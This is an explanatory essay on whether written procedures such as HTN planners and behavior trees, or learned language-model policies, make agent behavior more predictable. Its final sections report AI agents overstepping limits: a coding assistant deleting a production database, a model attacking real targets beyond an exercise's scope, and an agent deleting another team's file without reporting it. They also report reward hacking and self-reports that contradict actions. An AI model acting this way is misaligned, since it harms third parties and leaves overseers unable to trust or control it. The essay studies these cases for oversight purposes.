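# Explicit procedures and learned policies as a basis for predictable agent behavior

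## Authored procedures, learned policies and the meaning of "predictable"

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that observes its situation, acts, observes the result and acts again. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework prepared for the Australian government, describes this cycle as plan, act, observe and repeat, and notes that chess engines, self-driving cars and rule-based automation all run some version of it. Agents differ in the source of their choices of action, which people can write down in advance or training can produce.

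An authored procedure is a description of what to do, written by people and readable by both people and the agent. A learned policy is a mapping from situations to actions, learned in training and stored in numerical parameters, often billions of them. Companies that sell agent-building tools often recommend written procedures to customers who want predictable behavior. Whether that advice is sound, and what drawbacks it has, depends a good deal on what "predictable" means.

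### One refund request, handled twice

Suppose a customer tells an online shop that a $60 kettle arrived cracked last week, attaches a photograph and asks for a refund. Under an authored procedure, a program looks up the order. If the parcel arrived more than thirty days ago, the program sends a standard refusal. Otherwise, if the item cost less than $100 and there is a photograph, it refunds the card used for the purchase. Every other request goes to an employee. A manager who has never programmed could read these few rules and predict that the customer will get a refund.

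The shop could instead use a language-model agent, which is a language model that repeatedly chooses an action, such as a call to a software tool, and sees the result. The model receives the customer's message, the shop's refund rules in plain English and a list of tools for finding orders, issuing refunds and sending replies. When it produces a tool call, the surrounding software runs it and returns the result, and this repeats until the model produces a closing reply. The outcome may well match the program's. But the model may also ask for a second photograph, offer a replacement kettle, or grant a refund on day thirty-one because the customer mentions a stay in hospital, which some shops would count as an improvement. Anyone can read the rules in the model's instructions, but they are only one input to the learned policy, and the model's parameters determine how much weight they get.

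Few working systems are purely authored or purely learned. Anthropic's *Building effective agents* uses "agents" for systems in which the model directs its own steps and "workflows" for those in which code fixes the path and calls a model at certain points. A workflow puts learned parts inside a written procedure. For example, a model might sort incoming messages into refund requests, technical problems and general questions, and code then sends each kind down its own track. Other systems put written limits around a learned policy. The model picks its own steps, but software halts it after a set number of them, waits for a person's approval before money moves, or rejects any refund above $100. Microsoft's documentation for its workflow tools places most real applications somewhere in the middle, with developers choosing for each step whether a model, ordinary code or a person should decide.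 The comparison between authored and learned therefore applies to parts of systems at least as often as to whole systems.

### How fixed procedures came back

Planning researchers worked out the basic idea of hierarchical task network (HTN) planning in the mid-1970s. An HTN planner uses written methods to break a task into subtasks until only executable actions remain. Planners such as O-Plan and SIPE-2 used this approach in the 1980s and 1990s, followed by SHOP and SHOP2. *Applications of SHOP and SHOP2* (Nau, Au and colleagues, 2005) describes the methods as the "standard operating procedures" of a domain and says that they often correspond well to how users think about a problem.

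The approach suits work whose steps someone has already worked out. In *HTN Acting*, de Silva (2018) calls it practical and efficient when such procedures are available, but often they are missing or incomplete. The US Naval Research Laboratory used SHOP in a prototype for planning evacuations, and Nau and colleagues report that only some of the necessary knowledge could be written as formal rules. The system drew on fragments of past evacuations for the rest and left a human expert in charge of the plan.

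Learned policies took over many jobs for which nobody could write down the steps. *Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2016) described machine learning as an increasingly popular basis for automated decisions, in which the rule emerges from data "sometimes in ways that no human can explain". Language models later let agents handle a wider range of tasks than any procedure library had. According to Reid and colleagues, training on tasks with checkable results has rapidly improved their use of tools since late 2024.

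Firms that deploy these agents have meanwhile been reintroducing fixed steps. Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Agents in Production*, interviewed 20 teams whose agents served real users and found that 16 relied on predefined workflows, generally adapted from an existing business process. One system that prepares insurance approvals for clinicians always looks up coverage, then reviews medical necessity, then searches for risks. The model has some freedom in how it carries out each step but can't change the sequence. In the accompanying survey, 68% of deployed agents ran at most ten steps before a person intervened. The sample relied on the researchers' own contacts, and models have improved a great deal since the 2025 interviews, so the proportions may have changed. The interviewed teams said they chose this approach for controllability and reliability, and knew they were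 giving up capability in return.

*Building an internal agent*, an engineer's account from the company Imprint, describes a model meant to tag chat messages once the code changes they linked to had been merged. It sometimes tagged messages whose changes had not been merged, and colleagues then stopped looking at code that still needed review. So the team added a way to run such jobs from a script, which goes through code review like any other software and calls a model only where a step needs one.

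### Five properties under one word

Anthropic says workflows offer "predictability and consistency" on well-defined tasks, and Microsoft calls a workflow with no model in it "fully predictable". "Predictable" covers several properties, and a system can have some without the others. In *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom and Yudkowsky list transparency, auditability and predictability as separate criteria for software that takes over social functions. They explain predictability by comparison with courts that follow precedent, where people can write contracts because they know how a judge will read them.

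Transparency is how far a person can read and understand what specifies the agent's behavior. Auditability is whether someone can establish afterwards what the agent did and which instruction or reason led to it. A system can be transparent without being auditable. Kroll and colleagues give the example of the US Diversity Visa Lottery, whose software puts applicants in random order and appears to take its random numbers from the computer's operating system. Even if the State Department published all the code, nobody could re-run the draw to confirm that the right people won. Officials could solve this by choosing and recording a random starting value before the draw. Auditability is also possible without transparency. With the right cryptographic records, a tax authority could prove that it chose a taxpayer for audit under a rule it had settled in advance, without publishing the rule.

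Predictability is how well an observer can say in advance what the agent will do, and it divides into three parts:

- Repeatability is how far the agent does the same thing when the same situation comes round again.
- Forecastability is how often a person who studies the agent correctly says what it will do in a new situation.
- Boundedness is whether anyone can rule out some actions or outcomes in advance.

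Other papers define predictability differently. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) uses the term for calibrated confidence. An agent should complete 80% of the tasks on which it reports 80% confidence. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) uses it the same way. An agent could score perfectly on that measure even if nobody could predict which tools it would call. *A Bayesian Account of Measures of Interpretability in Human-AI Interaction* (2020), a paper from planning research, defines predictability as a person's ability to predict how a partly observed behavior will continue, which is closer to forecastability.

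*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) focuses on predicting outcomes, such as success or safety, and treats predicting every step as often impractical. Bostrom and Yudkowsky observe that the programmers of the chess computer Deep Blue could not predict its individual moves but had good reason to expect that those moves would tend to win. A shop's finance director may likewise be content with a sound forecast of monthly refunds, but the customer with the kettle needs a forecast about one case.

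Repeatability also depends on which part of an agent's behavior is compared across runs. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) distinguishes between the order of an agent's tool calls, the arguments in each call and the wording of the final reply. A refund agent could look up the purchase, check the rules and issue a refund in the same sequence on every run, but pay $60 on one run and $600 on the next.

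Being able to read a specification does not guarantee a good forecast either. Data & Society's *Transparency ≠ Accountability* gives the example of Heartbleed, a security flaw that entered OpenSSL's public code in 2011 and went unnoticed until 2014, although hundreds of thousands of web servers depended on that code and skilled programmers worked with it regularly. People are also poor judges of how well they can predict a system. In *Perceived System Predictability* (Schuff, Adel and Vu, 2026), 200 participants predicted the output of a program that classified the sentiment of texts. Explanations changed how predictable the program felt to them but not how accurately they predicted its output. More randomness made their predictions worse without lowering their sense that they could predict. A reviewer's report that a procedure seems clear is therefore only weak evidence that the reviewer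 can predict what it will do. A fair test would ask the reviewer for predictions and count the correct ones.

### Where the parts of predictability separate

Langton's ant is a repeatable agent, but nobody can forecast its path by reading its rules. The ant is a simulated creature on an endless grid of black and white squares. It turns right on a black square and left on a white one, then flips the square's color and moves forward one square. The rules involve no randomness, so the same starting grid always gives the same path. From a blank grid, the ant wanders without evident order for almost 10,000 steps, then begins repeating a 104-step pattern that moves it along a straight line forever. *Explaining Emergence* (2023) remarks that a mathematician who had never seen the ant run would have to simulate it step by step to find out where it ends up. When *Sideways on the highways* (2025) appeared,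 nobody had proved that the ant always reaches the straight line from a finite starting pattern. Simulation is possible here because the grid is the ant's whole world, but a shop owner cannot simulate next month's customers in the same way.

A language-model agent, by contrast, can be easy to forecast but have no firm bounds. Suppose the refund agent is instructed to pass large claims to an employee, and does so 99 times in 100. A prediction that it will pass on the next large claim will nearly always be right, but that record doesn't rule out a $10,000 payment on the hundredth. Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of their overall reliability score because an average would hide an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and does catastrophic harm in the remaining 1%. They cite Replit's coding assistant, which deleted a production database despite instructions that forbade it. An instruction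 to a learned policy changes how likely an action is, whereas a check in the payment software that blocks anything over $100 limits the size of each refund, but not the number of refunds.

Some agents have firm bounds but deliberately vary what they do within them. *Deployed ARMOR Protection*, by Pita, Jain and colleagues, describes software that Los Angeles International Airport began using in August 2007 to choose where police set up road checkpoints and which terminals dog patrols visit. The software models the problem as a game in which an attacker may watch the guards before acting, and it draws each schedule at random using weighted probabilities. Every draw comes from a defined set of checkpoints and patrols, so airport police can know what the software will never schedule, but neither they nor an attacker can know what it will schedule on a given day. Being able to forecast the schedule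 would defeat its purpose, as it would with the selection of tax returns for audit. Staff can also adjust or override a schedule to suit local constraints, according to *ARMOR security for Los Angeles International Airport* (2008).

A run can also be perfectly repeatable and wrong. Rabanser and colleagues' measure of consistent outcomes scores each task as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs in which the agent succeeds. An agent that always succeeds scores 1, one that succeeds half the time scores 0, and one that always fails also scores 1.

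In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, Mehta (2026) put 200 research questions to four language-model agents, ten times each, and counted the different sequences of actions. The agents' averages ranged from 2.3 to 4.2 sequences per question. Agents were more often correct when they were more repeatable. They were right 82–87% of the time where they kept to one or two sequences, against 41–65% where they used four or more. Yet on 5.5–10% of the questions, an agent kept to one or two sequences and usually answered wrongly. These cases made up 61% of the errors of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the most repeatable of the four. The true share is probably somewhat lower, because on the hardest questions about 30% of these supposed errors were correct answers in different wording.

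Authored procedures fail this way consistently. If the shop's programmer counts the thirty days from the order date when the manager meant the delivery date, the program will wrongly turn away the same customers every time. Kroll and colleagues call the consistent application of announced rules "procedural regularity", and they note that it does not make the rules good.

### The claim in its strongest form

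The strongest argument for authored procedures starts from the fact that people can read and approve the text an agent executes, which they cannot do with a learned policy. On this view, transparency would also bring forecastability, auditability and boundedness, because people could know beforehand what the agent will do, prove afterwards what it did, and rule out everything else. Overseers of a learned policy would have to rely on tests, which cover only the situations somebody thought to try.

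Kroll and colleagues come close to this position when they write that computational processes can be "declared prior to use and verified afterwards". But they mean systems designed to be verifiable, and they deny that publishing the code is enough. The claim is not true of all written procedures. Langton's ant is a counterexample to knowing the behavior beforehand, and the visa lottery is a counterexample to proving it afterwards. The claim could still hold for the procedures that organizations write for their agents, since most of these are much more like the refund rules than like the ant.

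## How a task decomposition written by experts produces behavior

HTN planning is a favorable test of this claim, because people write every action the agent may take, every way of combining actions and every condition on their use. A SHOP-family planner starts from an initial state (a list of facts about the world), a list of tasks and a domain description containing operators and methods. An operator describes one basic action, its preconditions and its effects. A method lists subtasks and the conditions for its use. *Hierarchical Task Network planning in the Goal Lifecycle* (2026) still defines a planning problem by these parts.

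Nau and colleagues illustrate the approach with a traveler who can walk or take a taxi. Here is their description, slightly tidied, with distances in miles and money in dollars:

```
method travel-by-foot, for the task travel(a, x, y)
    condition:  distance(x, y) ≤ 2
    subtasks:   walk(a, x, y)

method travel-by-taxi, for the task travel(a, x, y)
    condition:  cash(a) ≥ 1.50 + 0.50 × distance(x, y)
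    subtasks:   call-taxi(a, x), ride-taxi(a, x, y), pay-driver(a, x, y)

operator walk(a, x, y)
    needs:      a is at x
    effect:     a is at y

operator call-taxi(a, x)
    needs:      nothing
    effect:     the taxi is at x

operator ride-taxi(a, x, y)
    needs:      a and the taxi are at x
    effect:     a and the taxi are at y

operator pay-driver(a, x, y)
    needs:      cash(a) ≥ 1.50 + 0.50 × distance(x, y)
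    effect:     cash(a) falls by that amount
```

In the original, the taxi method has a subtask called "ride", while the operator is called "ride-taxi" and has no slot for the destination. People overlook the difference, but SHOP2 matches tasks to operators by name. If someone entered the original unchanged, the planner would find nothing that carries out "ride" and would never produce a taxi trip.

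### From a task to a plan

The planner takes the first task on its list. If the task is a basic action, the planner checks the action's conditions, applies its effects to the description of the state and moves to the next task. Otherwise it looks for a method whose conditions hold and puts that method's subtasks at the front of the list. If an action's conditions fail or no method applies, the planner backtracks to the last point where it had another option and tries that option.

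```
plan(state, tasks):
    if tasks is empty: return an empty plan
    t = first task;  rest = the other tasks
    if t is a basic action:
        if t's conditions fail in state: return FAILURE
        p = plan(state after t's effects, rest)
        return FAILURE if p is FAILURE, otherwise t followed by p
    for each method m for t, in written order:
        if m's conditions hold in state:
            p = plan(state, m's subtasks followed by rest)
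            if p is not FAILURE: return p
    return FAILURE
```

Nau and colleagues call this strategy ordered task decomposition. The planner chooses actions in the order the agent will perform them, so at each step it has a complete description of the expected state. For instance, it can compare a fare with a specific amount of cash instead of having to consider the different amounts the traveler might have left.

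Suppose the traveler is at home with $20 and wants to reach a park eight miles away. The walking method doesn't apply because the park is more than two miles away. The taxi method requires $1.50 + 8 × $0.50 = $5.50, which the traveler has, so the planner replaces the travel task with the three taxi subtasks. Calling a taxi puts it at the traveler's home, which satisfies the condition for riding. Riding moves the taxi and the traveler to the park, and paying the driver leaves the traveler with $14.50. The task list is now empty, so the planner returns the plan to call a taxi, ride to the park, and pay the driver, before any of these steps has been carried out.

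With $5 instead of $20, neither method applies and the planner returns failure. A person might notice that $5 pays for exactly seven miles and walk the last one. The planner cannot produce this plan because no method combines a ride with a walk.

If the park is only 1.5 miles away and the traveler has $20, both methods apply. The algorithm in *SHOP2* (Nau, Au and colleagues, 2003) leaves the choice open, but a working program has to try one first. The pseudocode above tries methods in written order, so the traveler walks. Swapping the two methods would make the traveler take a taxi and arrive with $17.75. Users can also ask SHOP2 for the lowest-cost plan. Each action costs 1 by default, so walking, which takes one action, costs less than the taxi, which takes three. If cost were measured in minutes, SHOP2 might choose the taxi. SHOP2 also accepts a time limit on this search and returns the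 best plan it has found when time runs out. The same request could then produce different plans on a fast computer and a slow one, and someone reading the methods would not notice this.

The planner can reverse an early choice when a later task fails. If the taxi method comes first and a second task is to buy an $18 concert ticket at the park, the traveler would have only $17.75 after the ride, so the condition for the purchase isn't met. The planner then discards the taxi steps, tries walking, and returns a plan in which the traveler buys the ticket and has $2 left.

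Authors can also prevent the planner from reconsidering a choice, perhaps without meaning to. The manual for SHOP3, a later version of the planner, gives the example of eating with a fork or a spoon. If the author writes the two options as branches of one method, the planner considers the spoon only when there is no fork. Writing them as two separate methods looks almost the same on the page but keeps both options available.

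### What a reader can work out in advance

For a description as small as the travel example, a reader can forecast every case without running anything:

| | Enough cash for the fare | Not enough cash |
|---|---|---|
| 2 miles or less | Walk or taxi, depending on the order of choice | Walk |
| More than 2 miles | Taxi | Failure |

The reader can also rule out some behavior. Every plan uses only the four listed actions, so the traveler will never take a bus or borrow money. No plan for a travel task has the traveler pay before the ride.

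Some of these bounds are firmer than others. The cash condition appears in both the taxi method and the pay-driver operator, so it holds for every plan that includes a payment. The two-mile limit appears only in the walking method. The walk operator allows any distance, so a new method that uses it could bypass the limit without any change to the original method. A limit meant to survive later additions should therefore go in the operator.

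Behavior is harder to predict by reading larger domain descriptions. SHOP2 lets conditions call outside programs, and in a planning competition its developers used a library of graph algorithms to find shortest paths. If distance(x, y) came from a mapping service, a reader would need to know what the service returns to predict the plan. An operator can also leave a choice open, for example by calling any free taxi when two are free. According to the SHOP3 manual, the planner does not check for this and picks one arbitrarily, which "can lead to unpredictable behavior".

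In SHOP2, authors can also leave the order of some subtasks open, so that steps from different tasks can alternate. In one example from Nau and colleagues, the task is to deliver two packages, and two trucks are free. Reserving a truck for the first package marks that truck as unavailable, so the planner has to use the other one for the second. Each method covers a single delivery, so a reader has to work out how the two deliveries affect each other. Some planners return a plan that is only partly ordered. *Lose the Order, Keep the Hierarchy* (2026) defines such a plan as executable if at least one ordering of its actions works, so other orderings may fail.

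### Plans as sentences

A grammar is a set of rules for replacing symbols with other symbols until only words remain. Höller, Behnke and colleagues (2019), in *Hierarchical Planning in the IPC*, point out how closely HTN planning resembles this. Basic actions correspond to words, and tasks that need breaking down correspond to the symbols that the rules replace. The travel methods amount to two rules:

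```
travel → walk
travel → call-taxi  ride-taxi  pay-driver
```

This grammar has two sentences, which are the only possible plans for a trip. The conditions rule out any plan that cannot be carried out from the starting state. For an eight-mile trip, one plan remains with $20 and none with $5.

Höller, Behnke and colleagues show in *Language Classification of Hierarchical Planning Problems* that when every method puts its subtasks in a fixed order, the possible sets of plans are exactly the context-free languages, which computer scientists also use to describe the syntax of programming languages. If no task can reappear inside its own decomposition, the set of plans is finite, so an overseer could in principle inspect every plan. But the set can still be very large. For example, twenty tasks in a row, with two methods each, allow about a million plans.

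Tasks that can appear among their own subtasks are useful, but they make behavior harder to predict. Suppose a new method splits a trip at an intermediate stop, so that travel from x to y becomes travel from x to z followed by travel from z to y. The traveler with $5 can now ride seven miles and walk one. But a traveler with no money can also walk all eight miles in four stretches of two, even though the two-mile limit on walking is unchanged. For HTN problems in general, no algorithm can always determine whether a plan exists.

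### The decomposition tree as an audit trail

The planner can keep a record of which method it used for each task. This record forms a tree, with the original task at the top and the actions of the plan at the ends of the branches:

```
travel(me, home, park)
    by method travel-by-taxi:
        call-taxi(me, home)
        ride-taxi(me, home, park)
        pay-driver(me, home, park)
```

An auditor can find out why the plan includes a payment of $5.50 by starting at pay-driver, going up to the taxi method and then to the travel task, and looking up the method's condition in the file. The planner added the payment by following the same path down from the task, so the auditor doesn't have to reconstruct the connection between action and instruction afterwards.

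A record of the decompositions also makes a plan much faster to check. Höller and colleagues propose an HTN planning competition in which each planner must submit its decompositions along with its plan, so the checker only has to confirm each step. Without the decompositions, the checker would have to search for a combination of methods that could have produced the list of actions. That problem is NP-complete, so the time needed can grow very quickly with the length of the plan.

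The trail has gaps. SHOP3 builds the tree only if the user asks for it, and its shorter printouts leave out internal operators, which do calculations for the planner and do not correspond to actions in the world. The travel tree above also leaves out the rejected option. An auditor would need a trace of the search, which is another optional setting, to learn that the planner considered walking and ruled it out because the trip was eight miles. The tree covers only planning, so a separate log has to record whether the taxi came and what the driver charged.

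### Planning first or choosing along the way

If a planner finishes before the agent moves, a supervisor can read the whole sequence of actions in advance and approve it or send it back. But the plan is based on the state of the world at planning time. *Formalisms for Robotic Mission Specification and Execution* (Filippone, Pettinari and Pelliccione, 2026), which compares ways to specify robot missions, finds that HTNs have no construct of their own for reacting to events during a mission. The surrounding software has to detect the change and call the planner again, and the supervisor's approval of the old plan does not cover the new one.

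Belief-desire-intention agents also follow written procedures, but they choose a procedure when a goal arises and begin acting on it at once. Beliefs are the agent's stored facts about the world, desires are its goals, and intentions are the procedures it has committed to. The Procedural Reasoning System is an early example, and AgentSpeak and JACK are tools for building such agents. The same methods can be used in either approach. de Silva describes a modified version of the SHOP planner that acted on each method as soon as it chose it, and says that this made the planner as responsive to changes as JACK.

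If an agent acts immediately and tries the taxi method first, it pays the fare and arrives at the park 25 cents short for the concert ticket. The planner made the same mistake but backtracked before any money was spent.

Recovery from failure can also produce behavior that no plan contains. De Silva's example is a Mars rover that has to pass soil data to its lander. One method is to drive to the lander and deliver both the data and the sample. The other, for when the battery is low, is to send only the data by radio. The rover starts on the first method, calibrates its instruments and moves its cameras. Then a separate image-processing task drains the battery too far for driving, so the rover switches to the radio method and finishes. No HTN plan for these tasks includes both the calibration and the radio link, because they belong to alternative methods. De Silva proves that without such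 mid-course replacements, successful runs produce exactly the action sequences that HTN planning allows, and that with them a run can fall outside that set. An observer who had listed every plan in advance would know all the actions the rover could take but would not have listed this sequence.

An agent's behavior also depends on when it checks whether a procedure applies. In AgentSpeak, according to de Silva, the agent checks at some point before the procedure's first action, but not necessarily immediately before. If the situation changes in between, the agent may carry out an action from a procedure whose written condition no longer holds, as long as the action's own conditions hold. De Silva's version rules this out by checking just before the first action.

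Behavior trees, which video game developers first used to control characters, recheck their conditions continually. The software sends a signal called a tick through the tree at regular intervals, and each part returns success, failure or "still running". A fallback node tries its branches in order and stops at the first one that succeeds or is still running. For the traveler, a fallback node could try walking first and the taxi second. At 1.5 miles the traveler walks because that branch comes first. In an HTN, as Filippone and colleagues note, the author is responsible for writing conditions that do not overlap.

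Continual checking can also produce unexpected behavior. Suppose the traveler starts eight miles from the park and the walking condition refers to the distance still to go. When the taxi comes within two miles of the park, the walking condition becomes true on the next tick, and the traveler gets out and walks without paying. An author can prevent this with nodes that store which branch is under way, but Filippone and colleagues point out that such memory makes the tree less responsive to change, and that responsiveness was the reason for using a behavior tree. A reader who knows all the current conditions and the status of each node can predict what the tree will do on the next tick, but predicting a whole run also requires predicting how those conditions will change.

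### What the planner guarantees

If an HTN planner has no bugs, its plans conform to the written model, meaning the initial state, operators and methods that people supplied. The methods break the original tasks down into the plan's actions, and each action's conditions hold in the state that the planner predicts for that moment. Erol, Hendler and Nau prove this for a general HTN planner in *UMCP*, where they show that a returned plan achieves the tasks "with respect to all the models that satisfy the methods and the operators". They also prove the converse, that when the planner fails to find a plan, none exists within the model. The traveler may still have a perfectly good way to reach the park on $5 that the model leaves out.

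The planner cannot guarantee what will happen when a plan is carried out. In the travel description, calling a taxi has no conditions and always succeeds, so no plan allows for a taxi that doesn't come. If the driver adds a $2 surcharge, the traveler ends up with $12.50, even though the plan was correct by the planner's standard. According to De Silva, looking ahead can guarantee that a goal is achievable only if no action fails and nothing in the environment interferes.

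The model can also be wrong from the start. At a planning competition in 2000, the SHOP team made mistakes in two of its hand-written domain descriptions. SHOP then produced incorrect solutions to some problems, and the judges disqualified it from both domains. For SHOP2, Nau and colleagues wrote a program that translated the competition's official operators into SHOP2's format. That gave them a correct starting point, but they still had to add the problem-solving knowledge by hand.

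## How a learned policy produces behavior and what testing can predict

A learned policy is a function π(a | h) that gives the probability of each action a the agent could take next, given the history h of the run so far. The history consists of the instructions, the observations and the agent's own earlier actions. For any one history, the probabilities add up to 1. Unlike an explicit procedure, a learned policy has no methods or operators to read.

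Suppose the customer with the cracked kettle has written in and the refund agent has looked up the order. Its policy might then look like this:

| Next action | Probability |
|---|---|
| Refund $60 | 0.90 |
| Ask for a second photograph | 0.07 |
| Pass the request to an employee | 0.02 |
| Anything else | 0.01 |

The last row includes every other tool call the agent could write, including a $600 refund. The shop's written refund program also fits this definition, but for each history it gives probability 1 to a single action. A reader can find that action by following the program's rules. The learned policy's 0.90 depends on billions of parameters, so nobody can find it by reading them. Someone with access to the model can compute such probabilities, but only for one history at a time.

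### How training sets the probabilities

Training by imitation uses recorded examples of what people did or wrote. For each example, the training software adjusts the parameters slightly so that the recorded action becomes more probable after the same history. Language models start this way, by learning to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large body of text. In training by reward, the agent tries a task many times, a grader scores each attempt, and the software makes the actions in high-scoring attempts more probable. Developers of language-model agents generally use both methods.

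Neither kind of training specifies what to do in a history that never came up, but the parameters still produce probabilities for it. When the traveler had $5 and eight miles to go, the HTN planner returned failure because no method covered the case. A learned policy would have produced some action, perhaps the sensible one of riding seven miles and walking the last, or perhaps a ride the traveler couldn't pay for.

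Training by reward also reinforces any behavior the grader scores well. If the shop trains its agent on customers' ratings, customers will rate generous refunds highly whether or not the shop's rules allow them, so the agent will become more likely to grant them.

### The agent loop

A language-model agent applies its policy over and over:

```
context = instructions + tool descriptions + customer's message
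repeat:
    action = a sample from policy(context)
    if action is a final reply: send it and stop
    result = output of the tool that the action calls
    context = context + action + result
```

The model generates an action token by token, and the surrounding software parses the finished text for the tool name and arguments. The model's parameters normally stay the same during a run, so whatever the agent finds out along the way can affect its later actions only through the context.

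Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) write in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* that such agents are more flexible than traditional automation, "often at the cost of predictability and interpretability". One reason is that each action sampled in the loop becomes part of the input for the next one, so if the agent asks for a second photograph, every later step starts from a different history. A supervisor also has no finished plan to approve beforehand. Developers can ask the model to write one, but the loop doesn't make the model follow it.

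### Why the same request can lead to different runs

The most obvious source of variation is sampling. A setting called temperature controls how random it is. At temperature 1, the software draws each token according to the model's own probabilities. At a temperature T below 1, it first raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1, which favors the more likely tokens. If two tokens have probabilities of 90% and 10%, a temperature of 0.5 changes these to about 98.8% and 1.2%. At temperature 0, the software always takes the most likely token.

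Even that does not guarantee identical runs. Mandl, Mandl and Häusl (2026), in *LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes*, cite numerical effects and the way servers batch requests from different users. Computers round the results of arithmetic, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits of the total, and the batch can affect that order. This usually makes no difference, but when two tokens are almost tied, it can change which one scores higher, and the rest of the run continues from that token.

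Variation also comes from the input. Two customers will describe the same cracked kettle differently, and a search tool may return different results from one day to the next. The model's provider may also replace it with a newer version. Mandl and colleagues therefore recommend fixing and recording the prompt, model version, sampling settings and tool permissions before a run.

Agents seem to vary less in the order of their tool calls than in the arguments. Dhage (2026), in *Harness Engineering for Predictable Agentic Systems*, cites a study of six models on 19 tool-calling tasks. Repeated runs scored about 0.87 for similarity in the order of tools but only about 0.69 for consistency in the arguments. The shop needs consistency more in the arguments, because they include the size of a refund.

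In Dhage's own experiment, two small open-weight models calculated expected losses on a set of loans and classified the clauses of a contract, 100 times each at low temperature. Without added constraints, the share of runs that exactly matched the most common one ranged from 42% to 91%. Most of the differences were in how the model worded its plan, such as "load_document" on one run and "Load Document" on another. The tool calls and outputs hardly varied, and the models completed 97–100% of the tasks correctly. Mandl and colleagues propose counting two results as equivalent if they agree on every property that later steps use. By that standard, the agents were far more repeatable than by exact match.

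### What a clean test record supports

Overseers can't work out a learned policy's behavior by reading it, so they run the agent and count its failures. If it fails with probability p on each run and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. Even after a clean record, p may be above zero, so statisticians calculate the largest p that would still give such a record at least a 5% chance. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives a p of roughly 3/n, a result known as the rule of three.

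After 300 runs without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 1%. For a shop with 10,000 claims a month, that bound allows about 100 failures a month. One failure in the 300 runs would raise the bound to about 1.6%. The shop would need about 30,000 runs without a failure to lower the bound to one in 10,000. The payment software's $100 limit doesn't need this kind of sampling, provided that the code is correct and the agent has no other way to pay.

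Small failure rates matter more in long tasks. If steps are independent, an agent that gets each step right 99% of the time will complete 50 steps without an error in about 61% of its runs (0.99⁵⁰). At 99.9% per step, the figure is 95%. These are the success rates if any error makes the run fail, so agents that notice and repair their mistakes will succeed more often.

A similar calculation applies to repeated trials. If an agent succeeds at a task 90% of the time, it will succeed in all of eight trials with a probability of 0.9⁸, about 43%. But an agent that averages 90% over many tasks might instead always succeed at nine tasks in ten and always fail at the tenth, in which case it would pass all eight trials on 90% of the tasks. Since both agents have the same average, a tester can distinguish them only by running the same task repeatedly. The second agent is much easier to manage, because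 the shop can give an employee the kind of task that the agent always fails.

### When the samples mislead

These calculations assume that the runs are independent and that they come from the same distribution as future use. Testers often break the first assumption without noticing. If the shop writes 30 sample requests and runs each ten times, it has 300 runs, but whether the agent succeeds may depend almost entirely on the request. In that case the shop effectively has 30 independent samples, and if it sees no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate is closer to 10% than to 1%.

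Independence also fails between agents. Reid and colleagues warn that agents built on similar models tend to be vulnerable to the same inputs, and that agents can reinforce each other's errors instead of evaluating them independently. If a shop has two agents check each refund and each misses one bad claim in 100, both will miss only one in 10,000 if their errors are independent, but still one in 100 if they always miss the same claims.

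The second assumption fails whenever real requests differ from the test requests. Employees who write test cases in March may not think of the gifts that people return in January. Some customers will also look for wording that gets an undeserved refund and share it once they find it, so a request that was one in a million during testing can become common within a week. Reid and colleagues recommend testing in stages that gradually increase the agent's exposure to real consequences. The later samples are then closer to actual use, but they still cannot include next year's requests.

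### Forecasting from aims and competence

People can often predict what a learned policy will do without any statistics. A manager who believes that the refund agent reads English well and aims to apply the shop's rules will expect it to refund the kettle. The manager can use the same belief to predict what the agent will do in cases the rules never mention, such as when a customer sends a video of the crack instead of a photograph. To predict how the written program would handle the video, the manager would have to find out which file types it counts as a photograph. Deep Blue's programmers made the same kind of prediction when they forecast that it would tend to win.

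Such forecasts go wrong when the observer has mistaken the agent's aim. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) describes the classic demonstration. The researchers trained agents by reward to play CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, so aiming for the coin and aiming for the end of the level would have earned the same reward. When the researchers moved the coin elsewhere, the agents still dealt skillfully with the obstacles but often ran past the coin to the end of the level.

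This is called goal misgeneralization. The agent's competence carries over to new situations, but the goal it appears to pursue is not the one its designers had in mind. An observer who had watched a million training levels could have predicted with great success that the agent would get the coin, and testing on more levels of the same kind would only have made the observer more confident. Moving the coin separated the two goals and exposed the problem, but somebody had to think of that test.

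For language-model agents, it is harder to list the candidate goals and the tests that would tell them apart. In one serious case in July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) asked Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network as an exercise. AISI had deliberately left internet access on, and the model's usual safeguards against hacking were off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the scope of the exercise in nine of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organizations. If the true rate was about one in five, a tester who stopped after ten runs would have had roughly a 10% chance of seeing nothing wrong.

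In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the exercise in simulation. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was attacking were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when the researchers asked it directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other companies. An overseer therefore can't rely on asking an agent what it would do.

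The behavior would fit goal misgeneralization if the model had trained mostly on practice networks, where attacking anything within reach harms nobody. Confirming that explanation would take an experiment like the CoinRun one, in which researchers vary the training and compare the results. Some research on language models has connected training with later behavior. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) mentions Anthropic's August research, in which models that had learned to cheat during training went on to more serious misbehavior.

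### How often agents cheat

Cheating of this kind, also called reward hacking, means using a shortcut that defeats the purpose of the task to get a high score or apparent success. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in shared file storage. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report.

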